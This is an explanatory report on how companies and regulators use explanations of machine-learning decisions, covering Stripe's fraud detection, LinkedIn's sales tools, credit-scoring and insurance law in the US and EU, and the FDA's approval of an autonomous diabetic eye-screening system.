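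Merchants still want to know why Radar turned away a good customer. Since 2020, Stripe has shown them some of the facts behind a decision, such as whether the cardholder's name matches the email address and how many cards people have used from the same internet address. It later added maps and lists of related payments. Stripe's engineers also use a table of the variables that most raised or lowered a score to settle support cases. Merchants can respond by sending Stripe better data or writing their own rules for blocking payments. This could well keep customers and save support time, but the article reports no test of either.

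In 2025 Stripe announced a payments foundation model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Emily Sands, the company's head of data and AI, described it in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. The model turns each payment, together with the recent history of the card, device and merchant, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar payments get similar lists. Its first big success was in detecting card testing, in which criminals try out stolen cards with tiny purchases hidden in a large merchant's normal traffic. The detection rate at large merchants rose from 59% to 97%, but Sands did not give a false alarm rate with those figures.

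Before using the new model on live payments, Stripe had it label suspicious ones for human experts to check, then trained the older detector on the corrected labels. The older detector improved greatly because its main fault had been in its training data. Stripe needed the new model, which was more opaque, to find that fault.

Other teams at Stripe can add the embeddings to their own models, and Sands said a new detector can now take a weekend instead of three months. But a number in an embedding has no plain meaning like "cards used from this address", so it is harder to turn into a reason a merchant could check. Stripe had a version that wrote explanations in words, but in 2025 it was too slow for live payments.

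*Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch, May 2026) reported that fraud models customised for individual businesses were catching at least 15% more fraud for early users, with no increase in false alarms. Platforms that host many merchants also get AI-powered explanations of why Radar has flagged an account. Stripe's figures need care because it sells the product. Sands said that dispute rates among Stripe's customers had fallen 17% in a year, while the product page *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* gives 17% as the average reduction over three years. None of the figures shows how much of the benefit comes from explaining decisions rather than improving them.

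### LinkedIn's reasons for sales staff

LinkedIn gave explanations to people whose job was to act on them, the staff who sell its job advertisements and recruiting software to companies. Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad (2021), in *CrystalCandle*, describe how the system turned a model's score into sentences:

1. A model with more than 100 variables scores how likely a customer is to buy more job advertisements.
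2. SHAP or a similar method picks out the variables that mattered most to that customer's score.
3. The system groups related variables. For example, "job_view_s3" and "job_view_s4" are the views per job two months ago and last month.
4. A template with blanks turns each group into a sentence, such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month."
5. The system ranks the sentences by their most important variable, drops those that overlap and shows the top few.

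These sentences state facts about the customer but don't explain how the model used them. In a mocked-up example from a later LinkedIn paper, one reason for expecting a customer to spend more is that 113 employees have left. The departures could mean that the company has vacancies to fill or that it is in decline, and the salesperson has to guess which.

LinkedIn's staff wrote the groups and templates by hand and held several working sessions with salespeople who found some sentences confusing. A second product reused more than 80% of the first one's templates, which cut preparation time by more than half. Yang and colleagues chose templates because training a neural network to write the sentences would have required many written examples, and salespeople hadn't recorded their reasoning. Today's language models could write such sentences without those examples.

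The early results were encouraging but inconclusive. In a three-month test, 17.0% of sales opportunities led to a larger purchase when salespeople saw the alerts, compared with 14.0% when they didn't. If the alerts had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Average spending per account doubled, but the reported standard errors don't match the reported significance level, so that result deserves little weight.

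Jena, Yang and Tan (2023), in *Unlocking Sales Growth*, ran a larger test of a tool that predicted how each customer's spending would change at renewal. They randomly split each salesperson's accounts into two groups and showed the salesperson scores with reasons for one group and neither for the other. Each group had about 4,500 accounts in total. Over six months, renewal bookings relative to target were 8.08% higher for the accounts with scores, counting only salespeople who had opened the tool at least once. Jena and colleagues give no margin of error.

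Dividing each salesperson's customers was fairer to the staff, whose pay depended on sales, but it makes the gain to LinkedIn uncertain. Salespeople have limited time, so the scores may have drawn their attention away from the other customers. If bookings rose 4% among customers with scores and fell almost 4% among the others, the test would show the same 8% difference, but LinkedIn would have earned nothing extra. A later comparison found that bookings relative to target were 20.4% higher for salespeople who became regular users than for similar colleagues who didn't, but the regular users had chosen to use the tool more and may simply have been keener.

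The test also can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the scores, because nobody saw scores alone. Salespeople in a focus group had said they needed the reasons before they could act, so the reasons may have persuaded them to use the tool. But the fraud analysts studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues worked faster with the score alone, even though they felt more confident with explanations. Jena and colleagues write that they couldn't run another randomised test once every salesperson had the scores. They could still have hidden only the reasons for a random half of the accounts.

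## Credit scoring and insurance pricing, where the law asks for reasons

Unlike LinkedIn, which could choose whether to give its salespeople reasons, an American lender that turns down a loan application owes the applicant an explanation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to announce its decision. The refusal letter, called an adverse action notice, must include the reasons or instructions for getting them. The same duty applies whether the lender uses a ten-line scorecard or a neural network, so it may use an opaque model as long as it can still work out the reasons.

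### What a rejection letter must contain

Section 1002.9 of the regulation requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or of its internal standards. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the lender denied the loan because of the age of the applicant's car, the letter must say so, even if the reason looks odd. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

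The rule does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a compliant letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the decision relied on a credit report. The lender must then disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered that score (five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries). These disclosures don't replace the reasons for the refusal, because the lender may have refused someone for a reason that isn't in the credit report.

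### From a scorecard to a letter

A scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 200 and an applicant gets 155. To find the reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of some reference group, and the largest shortfalls go into the letter. The CFPB's commentary allows two reference groups: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants. With invented figures:

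| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | **35** |
| Share of credit limit used | 25 | 45 | **20** | 50 | **25** |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | **15** | 47 | 17 |
| Recent credit applications | 35 | 37 | 2 | 38 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 25 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
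| **Total** | **155** | **202** | **47** | **240** | **85** |

If the letter gives two reasons, the first method produces "share of credit limit used" and "length of credit history". The second produces "late payments" and "share of credit limit used". Late payments drop off the first list because people who barely passed also had plenty of them. Both letters are lawful and the whole calculation is open to inspection, yet the applicant's main problem differs between them. So even with a fully readable model, someone has to choose the comparison that determines the reasons.

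### The same letter from boosted trees

Boosted trees have no points to subtract. How much late payments hurt an applicant's score may depend on how much the applicant owes. If it does, the lender needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two variables. A common choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study used, calculates or estimates Shapley values for a model's predictions.

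The method starts from a reference customer and changes that customer into the applicant one variable at a time, noting how much each change moves the prediction. Because the result depends on the order of the changes, the method averages over every possible order. In symbols, variable i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of variables, the sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and v(S) is the prediction when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the reference.

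Take a lender that rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. The reference customer has no late payments, low balances and a long credit history. The applicant has late payments, high balances and a short history. The model's predictions, again invented, are:

| Features taken from the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Late payments | 10% |
| High balances | 6% |
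| Short history | 11% |
| Late payments and high balances | 24% |
| Late payments and short history | 17% |
| High balances and short history | 13% |
| All three | 31% |

Late payments add 6 points of risk if they come before high balances in the order and 18 if they come after. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so the Shapley value of late payments is the average, 12. High balances add 14 points if they come after late payments and 2 if they come before, which averages 8. A short history always adds 7. The three values sum to 27 points, the difference between 4% and 31%.

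There are simpler ways to find a reason. The lender could give the reference customer one of the applicant's faults at a time, or it could repair the applicant's faults one at a time:

| Method | Late payments | High balances | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one fault to the reference customer | 6 | 2 | **7** |
| Shapley value | **12** | 8 | 7 |
| Repair one fault in the applicant | **18** | 14 | 7 |

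The short history is the main reason by the first method but ranks last by the other two. It would also be the least useful reason to give the applicant, because with a long history their risk would still be 24% and the lender would still reject them. Clearing up the late payments would lower the risk to 13%, and paying off the balances would lower it to 17%, either of which would be enough for approval.

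On a scorecard the effects add up, so the three methods give identical answers once the lender has picked a reference group. Shapley values then reproduce the subtraction that the CFPB describes. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its own two, but it's hard to know what that means for boosted trees, which don't give each factor a separate score. A lender using boosted trees therefore bears some legal risk that a lender with a scorecard avoids. It also has the extra work of sorting hundreds of overlapping variables into phrases that a customer can understand.

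### American rules in late 2026

The CFPB has said less about such models since 2025. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that using a complex algorithm was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. It withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned lenders against relying on the checklist in its sample letters unless the ticked reasons were specific and the principal ones. The web page for that circular now reads only "Content has been archived", which doesn't show whether the bureau has withdrawn it. Withdrawing the 2022 circular changed neither the Act nor Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants the same reasons. They now have less advice on how to produce those reasons and probably less fear of being caught if they fail to give them.

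Supervisors also check that banks understand the weaknesses of their own models. This work is called model risk management. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the framework that had governed it since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also scrapped its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

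The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies treat complexity as a source of risk and expect more rigorous testing of more complex and important models, so a scorecard should be cheaper to test than boosted trees doing the same job. But they don't require models to be readable. Where theory can't show that a model is sound, they list interpretability measures and comparison with other models among the practical ways to check it. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI.

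None of this requires an American bank to use a readable design. The bank needs a defensible letter and defensible model documentation, and an after-the-fact explanation can contribute to both.

### Europe: an explanation, not an algorithm

European law has moved towards requiring more. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it. Another Austrian court then asked what the company would have to do in practice.

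The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) on what a company must tell a customer about an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible.

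So a glass-box model does not satisfy the law by itself. A company that published all the points on its scorecard would make the model completely open, but it would still owe the customer an explanation of her own case. The judges' suggestion about different data resembles the third method in the table above, repairing one fault at a time, which works on an opaque model as well as a readable one. In the invented example, the letter could say that without the late payments the estimated risk would have been 13% and the lender would have approved the loan.

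The ruling also weakens secrecy as a defence. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. This is a commercial cost for a firm that sells scores, however simple or complex its formula is.

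### When the AI Act applies, and to which models

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, among other things. The Act also gives people affected by some AI-supported decisions a right to an explanation, and the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) gives credit scoring as an example. The main duties for credit scoring don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

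Private lenders' systems already in use by then will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. This gives lenders a reason to leave an old model unchanged, whether or not it is interpretable. It could also lead some to rush a new model into use in the autumn of 2027.

Lenders have other ways to avoid the high-risk classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that only sets the interest rate isn't high-risk, even if it uses the borrower's credit score, but one that also assesses the borrower is. Fraud detection is exempt, as is scoring used only for services the Commission doesn't consider essential, such as premium credit cards and holiday loans.

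The most valuable exemption may be for simple models. Finance lobbies pressed for it early, arguing in the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) that most credit scores come from traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the question divided the Commission's departments and delayed its guidelines. The banks got what they wanted on regression when the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) placed "linear or logistic regression methods" outside the definition of AI, on the grounds that they don't go beyond basic data processing.

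If that holds, a lender that uses a logistic scorecard avoids the Act's duties for credit scoring, which a lender that uses boosted trees has to meet. The simpler model would then save money directly, and unlike most of the benefits in the break-even calculation, this saving wouldn't depend on anybody reading the model.

The exemption may not hold. The sentence in question covers systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, which does not describe credit scoring well, and the guidelines also say they cannot provide a complete list of exempt systems or an automatic way to identify them. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the campaign group the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that logistic regression falls within the Act's definition. By April 2026 German banks and insurers feared that EU officials were reconsidering the exemption.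 They argue in the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) that regression should stay exempt because it is fully traceable, and that including it would hurt their competitiveness. They have an obvious interest in saying so and give no figures. Still, their lobbying shows that they value the exemption for models they already run.

### What a simple model costs a lender

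The best evidence on what lenders would lose comes from Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They used about 300,000 credit files, each with 518 variables, to predict which Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012 would default within two years. They trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. In the table below, the error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the actual outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would give an error of about 0.13.

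| Model | Variables | Error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 518 | 0.0934 | 0.867 |
| Logistic regression | 518 | 0.0955 | 0.863 |
| Linear regression | 518 | 0.0959 | 0.860 |
| Logistic regression on a commercial credit score | 1 | 0.1031 | 0.843 |
| Linear regression | 5 | 0.1103 | not given |

Blattner and colleagues treat the five-variable model as the one a regulator could fully understand, and it performs badly. In a related test, they approved everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%. The simple model accepted 63% of the people who later defaulted, compared with 53% for boosted trees. It also accepted slightly fewer of the people who repaid (88.2% compared with 89.7%).

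At those rates, if 850 of 1,000 applicants would repay, boosted trees would accept about 15 fewer defaulters and 12 more good customers than the simple model. If a default costs the lender $2,000 and a good customer earns it $200 (both figures are invented), using the simple model costs about $32,000 per 1,000 applicants. A lender with a million applicants a year would lose about $32 million annually, far more than it could plausibly save on debugging.

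But the rest of the table suggests that hardly any lender faces that choice. Linear regression on all 518 variables has almost the same error as boosted trees, so about 85% of the five-variable model's disadvantage comes from dropping the other 513 variables and only 15% from using straight lines. Even the single commercial credit score beats the five-variable model. Nobody can take in 518 weights at once, but real scorecards can use more than five variables and can give each one a curve or a set of steps, as the additive models for pneumonia did. Their error is probably much closer to that of boosted trees than to that of the five-variable model. The sample includes only people whom some lender had already approved, so the results may differ for riskier applicants.

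The credit-scoring contest that Rudin cites supports the same conclusion. FICO, the company behind America's best-known credit score, supplied about 10,000 records of homeowners applying for a line of credit, and Rudin's team won a prize with a readable model. But the records had only 23 variables, each already a sensible summary of someone's credit history, so an opaque model had little left to discover and few chances to do better.

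Many lenders compromise by using boosted trees with monotonic constraints. The constraints stop the predicted risk from falling when, say, the number of late payments rises and everything else stays the same. During training, the program rejects any branch that would break this rule. The model remains opaque, but it can't count a missed payment in someone's favour, which spares lenders the embarrassment of giving too few missed payments as a reason in their letters.

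Airbnb lost 1.6% of its bookings when it required a higher price to always lower a listing's score. Lenders have better grounds for such constraints, since it's hard to see why an extra missed payment would make a borrower safer. The loss in accuracy can be roughly estimated from the figures in Blattner and colleagues, where logistic regression had an AUC only about 0.005 below that of boosted trees. In logistic regression, each variable can only raise or only lower the predicted risk. Boosted trees held to the same directions should lose no more than 0.005, and probably less, because they can still fit curves. However, regression's directions are estimated from the data, and a lender may set different ones based on common sense.

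Constraints on the model don't guarantee sensible explanations of it either. Blattner and colleagues summarised their boosted trees with a five-variable linear formula, in which having more accounts at least 60 days overdue lowered the predicted risk of default, even though people with such accounts defaulted more often. The formula also included the percentage of accounts ever paid late. The two variables overlap so much that the formula probably gave one too much weight and used the other to offset it. A lender that based the reasons it gave customers on this formula would mislead them.

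Yet such summaries can still be useful to a regulator. Blattner and colleagues imagined one who wanted equal approval rates across racial groups. Without constraints, boosted trees approved the majority group 4.5 percentage points more often than minorities, and the lender's five-variable model 1.8 points more often. The researchers then let the lender keep boosted trees but fixed the weights in a five-variable summary of them. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the summary used the variables that best predicted repayment, and almost vanished when it used those that best distinguished the groups. In the second case the error rose to 0.1031, which erased more than half, but not all, of the boosted trees' advantage over the five-variable model. A regulator who knows what to look for may therefore get more from a narrow inspection of an opaque model than from a ban on opaque models.

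### Why insurers kept their multiplication tables

Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers insurance decisions as well as loans. An American insurer that charges someone more because of their credit report therefore has to tell them. But the stronger pressure for readable models comes from state regulators, who review prices for car and home insurance. State laws typically forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers defend their prices in documents called rate filings.

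For decades the usual pricing model has been the generalized linear model, or GLM, of which logistic regression is one kind. The kind that insurers use for prices normally multiplies a base rate by a factor for each fact about the customer:

premium = base × driver's age factor × area factor × annual mileage factor × …

Multiplying a base of $800 by factors of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 gives a premium of $1,296. The insurer can print every factor in its filing, so a regulator can recalculate any customer's premium by hand and ask for the claims data behind the factor of 1.5. The German insurers cite the same advantage of GLMs, that anybody can read each fact's influence directly from the model.

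Boosted trees have no such table. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, has written separate questions for reviewing tree-based models. Regulators may ask how many trees there are and how deep they go, which variables matter most, how predicted losses change with each variable, and why each variable should be related to claims. An insurer can answer all of these with after-the-fact explanations, but doing so takes more preparation and gives the regulator more to dispute.

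The insurer can also avoid the argument by training boosted trees privately, using them to find combinations that matter, such as young drivers in powerful cars, and adding those combinations to the GLM as extra factors. It then files only the GLM. This reverses the arrangement suggested for the pneumonia data, where a firm would use the readable model for checking and sell the opaque one.

The value of a readable filing depends on the state. In Texas, insurers can generally charge a new rate as soon as they file it, though the regulator can object later. In California, they need approval first. Unless there is a hearing, California law treats an application as approved 60 days after public notice, or at the latest 180 days after the state receives it, but insurers can waive these deadlines and often do. California also requires car insurance prices to depend most on a driver's safety record,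 then annual mileage, then years of experience. This is fairly easy to demonstrate for a model with separate factors, but not for one with thousands of interacting trees.

These are legal time limits, so they don't measure how much longer boosted trees take to approve than GLMs. Measuring that would require comparing GLM and tree-based filings from the same state and year, and adjusting for the size of the price rise, which may delay approval more than the type of model does.

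Insurers might be cautious anyway, because filing a new model together with a price rise could delay both. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year in premiums, needs a 5% rise to cover higher repair costs, and believes that boosted trees would earn it an extra $1 million a year by pricing risks more accurately. If it puts the rise and the new model in one filing, each month of delay costs about $500,000 ($417,000 from the rise and $83,000 from the model), so a two-month delay costs as much as the model would add in a year. If it files the rise using the old GLM and submits the new model separately, each month of delay to the model costs only $83,000.

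Europe's AI Act will put less pressure on car and home insurers. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the Act's high-risk list covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car or home insurance.

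## Diabetic eye screening and the approval of medical AI

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that diagnoses a complication of diabetes from photographs of the eye without a doctor checking the result. It was the first such device in any field of medicine, and its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. Nobody can recalculate its results by hand, as an insurance regulator can with a premium. But its developers built it to look for the same signs of disease as an eye doctor does, and they say this makes it more reliable and less biased. If this partly readable design also persuaded the FDA, it gave the company access to a market that had been closed, which was the largest return in the imaginary lender's break-even calculation.

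### Lesion detectors against a single network

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It leaves visible marks, called lesions, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how IDx-DR uses them:

1. A quality checker examines four photographs, two of each eye, and tells the operator if any need retaking.
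2. Separate detectors search for each kind of lesion. Most are neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images.
3. Another trained model combines the detectors' outputs into one result: the patient has more than mild disease, or doesn't.

Engineers can see which kind of lesion led to a result, but not how a detector recognised the lesion. The clinic sees only the final result, and the company keeps the code secret.

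Google's researchers instead trained a single network on about 128,000 photographs to diagnose directly from the image, with no separate step for detecting lesions such as microaneurysms (Gulshan, Stumpe and colleagues, 2016). On the same public collection of test photographs, Google's network had an AUC of 0.990 and an earlier version of IDx-DR had 0.980. The two groups relied on different experts for the correct answers, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that detecting lesions separately improved accuracy.

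The division does help with finding faults. In the trial that led to its approval, IDx-DR raised more false alarms among people under 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues could suggest that this was because younger retinas reflect more light, and the software can mistake the reflections for exudates. Engineers with a single network would have to rely on after-the-fact explanations. *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* describes one such network whose heat map highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but not microaneurysms near the edge. Engineers couldn't tell from the map alone whether the network had overlooked them too.

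### The trial behind the approval

IDx, the company that developed the system, enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and scans of the same patients, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results.

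The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After the researchers adjusted statistically for how they had recruited high-risk patients, its sensitivity (the share of sick people it detected) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of healthy people it cleared) was 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

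The company had agreed targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA, and the results exceeded both. But the trial formally tested only whether the true figures were above 75% and 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't prove that the software meets the 85% target. If all 40 people without a completed expert grading had counted against the software, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

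An almost identical version had scored 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop to the experts grading from better images and to patients being selected less strictly. The FDA couldn't have predicted it by reading the design, however clear the design was.

### What persuaded the FDA

One passage in the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, supports the developers. In it, the FDA notes that the software can analyse the "specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist", and that the company will make future improvements within the same medical framework. The reviewers evidently saw some value in the design.

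The rest of the summary is mostly about testing. It weighs the benefits of early detection against the risk of wrong results, using the trial as evidence for both. The FDA's rules for later devices of this type require a full description of the algorithm, clinical performance data, operator training, a plan for handling software changes and warnings on the label. They don't require lesion detectors or any explanation of an individual result.

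The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, gave a similar account. When Retinal Physician's *Conversations in Retina* asked how the company had worked with the FDA, he talked about the Wisconsin reading centre and the need to achieve high accuracy and show that the results held for all ethnic groups, but he didn't mention the lesion detectors.

The FDA took only three months to decide, but that speed is weak evidence about the design. Digital Diagnostics' *This AI screening tool for diabetic retinopathy makes a decision* reports that the agency had accepted the application as a "breakthrough device", a status that gives a product priority.

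The design may still have mattered because IDx-DR was first. Officials had no earlier device to compare it with, and they may have found it easier to trust software that looked for haemorrhages than software whose criteria nobody knew. The best evidence for this would be an opaque competitor that applied at the same time with equally good trial results and was refused. The FDA doesn't normally publish its refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether there was one.

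Three years after the approval, Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) called IDx-DR "explicitly not a black box system" in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*. They say its maker's ethical framework, which covers transparency as well as safety and fairness, led to validation under FDA oversight and a $55 payment from public insurers. Two of the three held shares in the company. The payment is for an automated eye examination, so a competitor with a different design can earn it too.

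The company also accepts liability for the software's performance, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an innovative but exceptional arrangement. It therefore has more reason to pay to find faults in the software than a firm that leaves doctors liable for its software's mistakes.

### Is the lesion-based design more robust?

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that because the detectors partly overlap, a small change to an image that fools one may not fool the others. They also expect less racial bias, because a haemorrhage is a sign of retinopathy in a patient of any race. In the trial, they found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but with only 198 patients who had the disease, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no single-network system for comparison, so it can't show that the detectors explain the result.

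For robustness they cite *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, by Shah, Lynch and colleagues, which concerns images altered slightly to fool a model. At least three of the researchers worked for IDx. *Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lynch, Shah and colleagues, 2017), an earlier abstract from the founder's university group, also concerns the weaknesses of competing designs. Deliberate tampering is a real risk where money depends on a diagnosis, but clinics more often deal with blurred photographs, cataracts and unfamiliar cameras. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for the Topcon camera used in the trial, so the robustness argument did not lead to authorisation for other cameras.

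*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared seven retinopathy systems on patients from American veterans' hospitals. Only one performed as well as human screeners, according to the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*. Ophthalmology 360's *Variations in specificity, safety amongst AI algorithms for diabetic retinopathy screening* reported preliminary results for six systems, whose sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% on the same 23,724 patients. Those results identify the systems only by letter, so readers can't tell whether lesion detectors helped.

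*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% by one grading standard and 68% by another, on the same patients. When two designs are tested in separate studies, a difference in their results could easily come from the grading standards instead of the designs.

### Rivals and the FDA's list

The FDA cleared a second autonomous system, EyeArt, in 2020 and a third, AEYE-DS, in 2022. The table gives their trial results; EyeArt's come from *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. The last two columns apply these results to 1,000 imaginary patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

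| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (2018) | 87.2% | 90.7% | 26 | 74 |
| EyeArt (2020) | 96% | 88% | 8 | 96 |
| AEYE-DS (2022) | 93.0% | 91.4% | 14 | 69 |

The trials had different patients, so the table can't be used to rank the systems, but it does show that lesion detectors didn't give IDx-DR an obvious lead. The makers of EyeArt and AEYE-DS keep their algorithms secret, and either system may contain lesion detectors, so these clearances don't prove that the FDA will accept a completely opaque network. But the rules for all three systems require proof of performance and let the company choose the design.

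Both rivals also had an easier route to market. IDx had to use the De Novo procedure, which is for new types of device. Its success created a legal category that let later companies use the 510(k) procedure, which requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. IDx therefore paid for a trial and paperwork that made it cheaper for competitors to enter the market, whether or not they copied its design.

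Most medical AI takes the 510(k) route. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval, the strictest procedure. Radiology accounts for 1,230, and none uses generative AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* cites the FDA's warning that the list isn't comprehensive. The list also doesn't record whether a device explains its results, so we can't tell from it how common explanations are.

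A readable design might still make updates cheaper, since engineers could improve one detector without changing the others. The FDA's remark about future improvements in IDx-DR hints at this. However, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that since 2022 the law has let companies agree on planned changes with the FDA in advance. Companies can do this without a readable design, which weakens its advantage.

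### The exemption for advice that doctors can check

For another kind of medical software, American law does reward explanation directly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, so a company can sell it without the FDA's permission. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, sets out four conditions:

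- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences.
- It works with medical information of the kind found in patients' records or published studies.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

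The first condition rules out IDx-DR and every other program that analyzes medical images, however interpretable it is. The fourth rules out advice on urgent decisions, because a doctor wouldn't have time to review it. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours doesn't.

Software can meet the fourth condition without a readable design. The FDA recommends that the company explain in plain language what information the software uses, how its method works in general, what data the developers relied on and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show the patient's details that matter to the recommendation. The FDA applies these recommendations to complex and secret software too, and lists AI among the acceptable methods.

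In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the written report and the rest of the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It still counts as a medical device because the doctor can't tell which information it considered, how representative the training cases were or which variables most influenced the advice.

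A glass-box model, like the one for pneumonia, could supply the last item directly. A company with boosted trees could try using SHAP to supply it, as a lender might for a rejection letter. The guidance says developers may need to test whether users understand the information, but it sets no standard for how accurately an explanation must describe the model's workings.

The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient toward companies than the 2022 version. The agency says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects more products to reach the market without review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), an opinion article, warns that these could include generative AI tools that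 suggest diagnoses. The guidance isn't binding, so a company that relies on it takes some legal risk.

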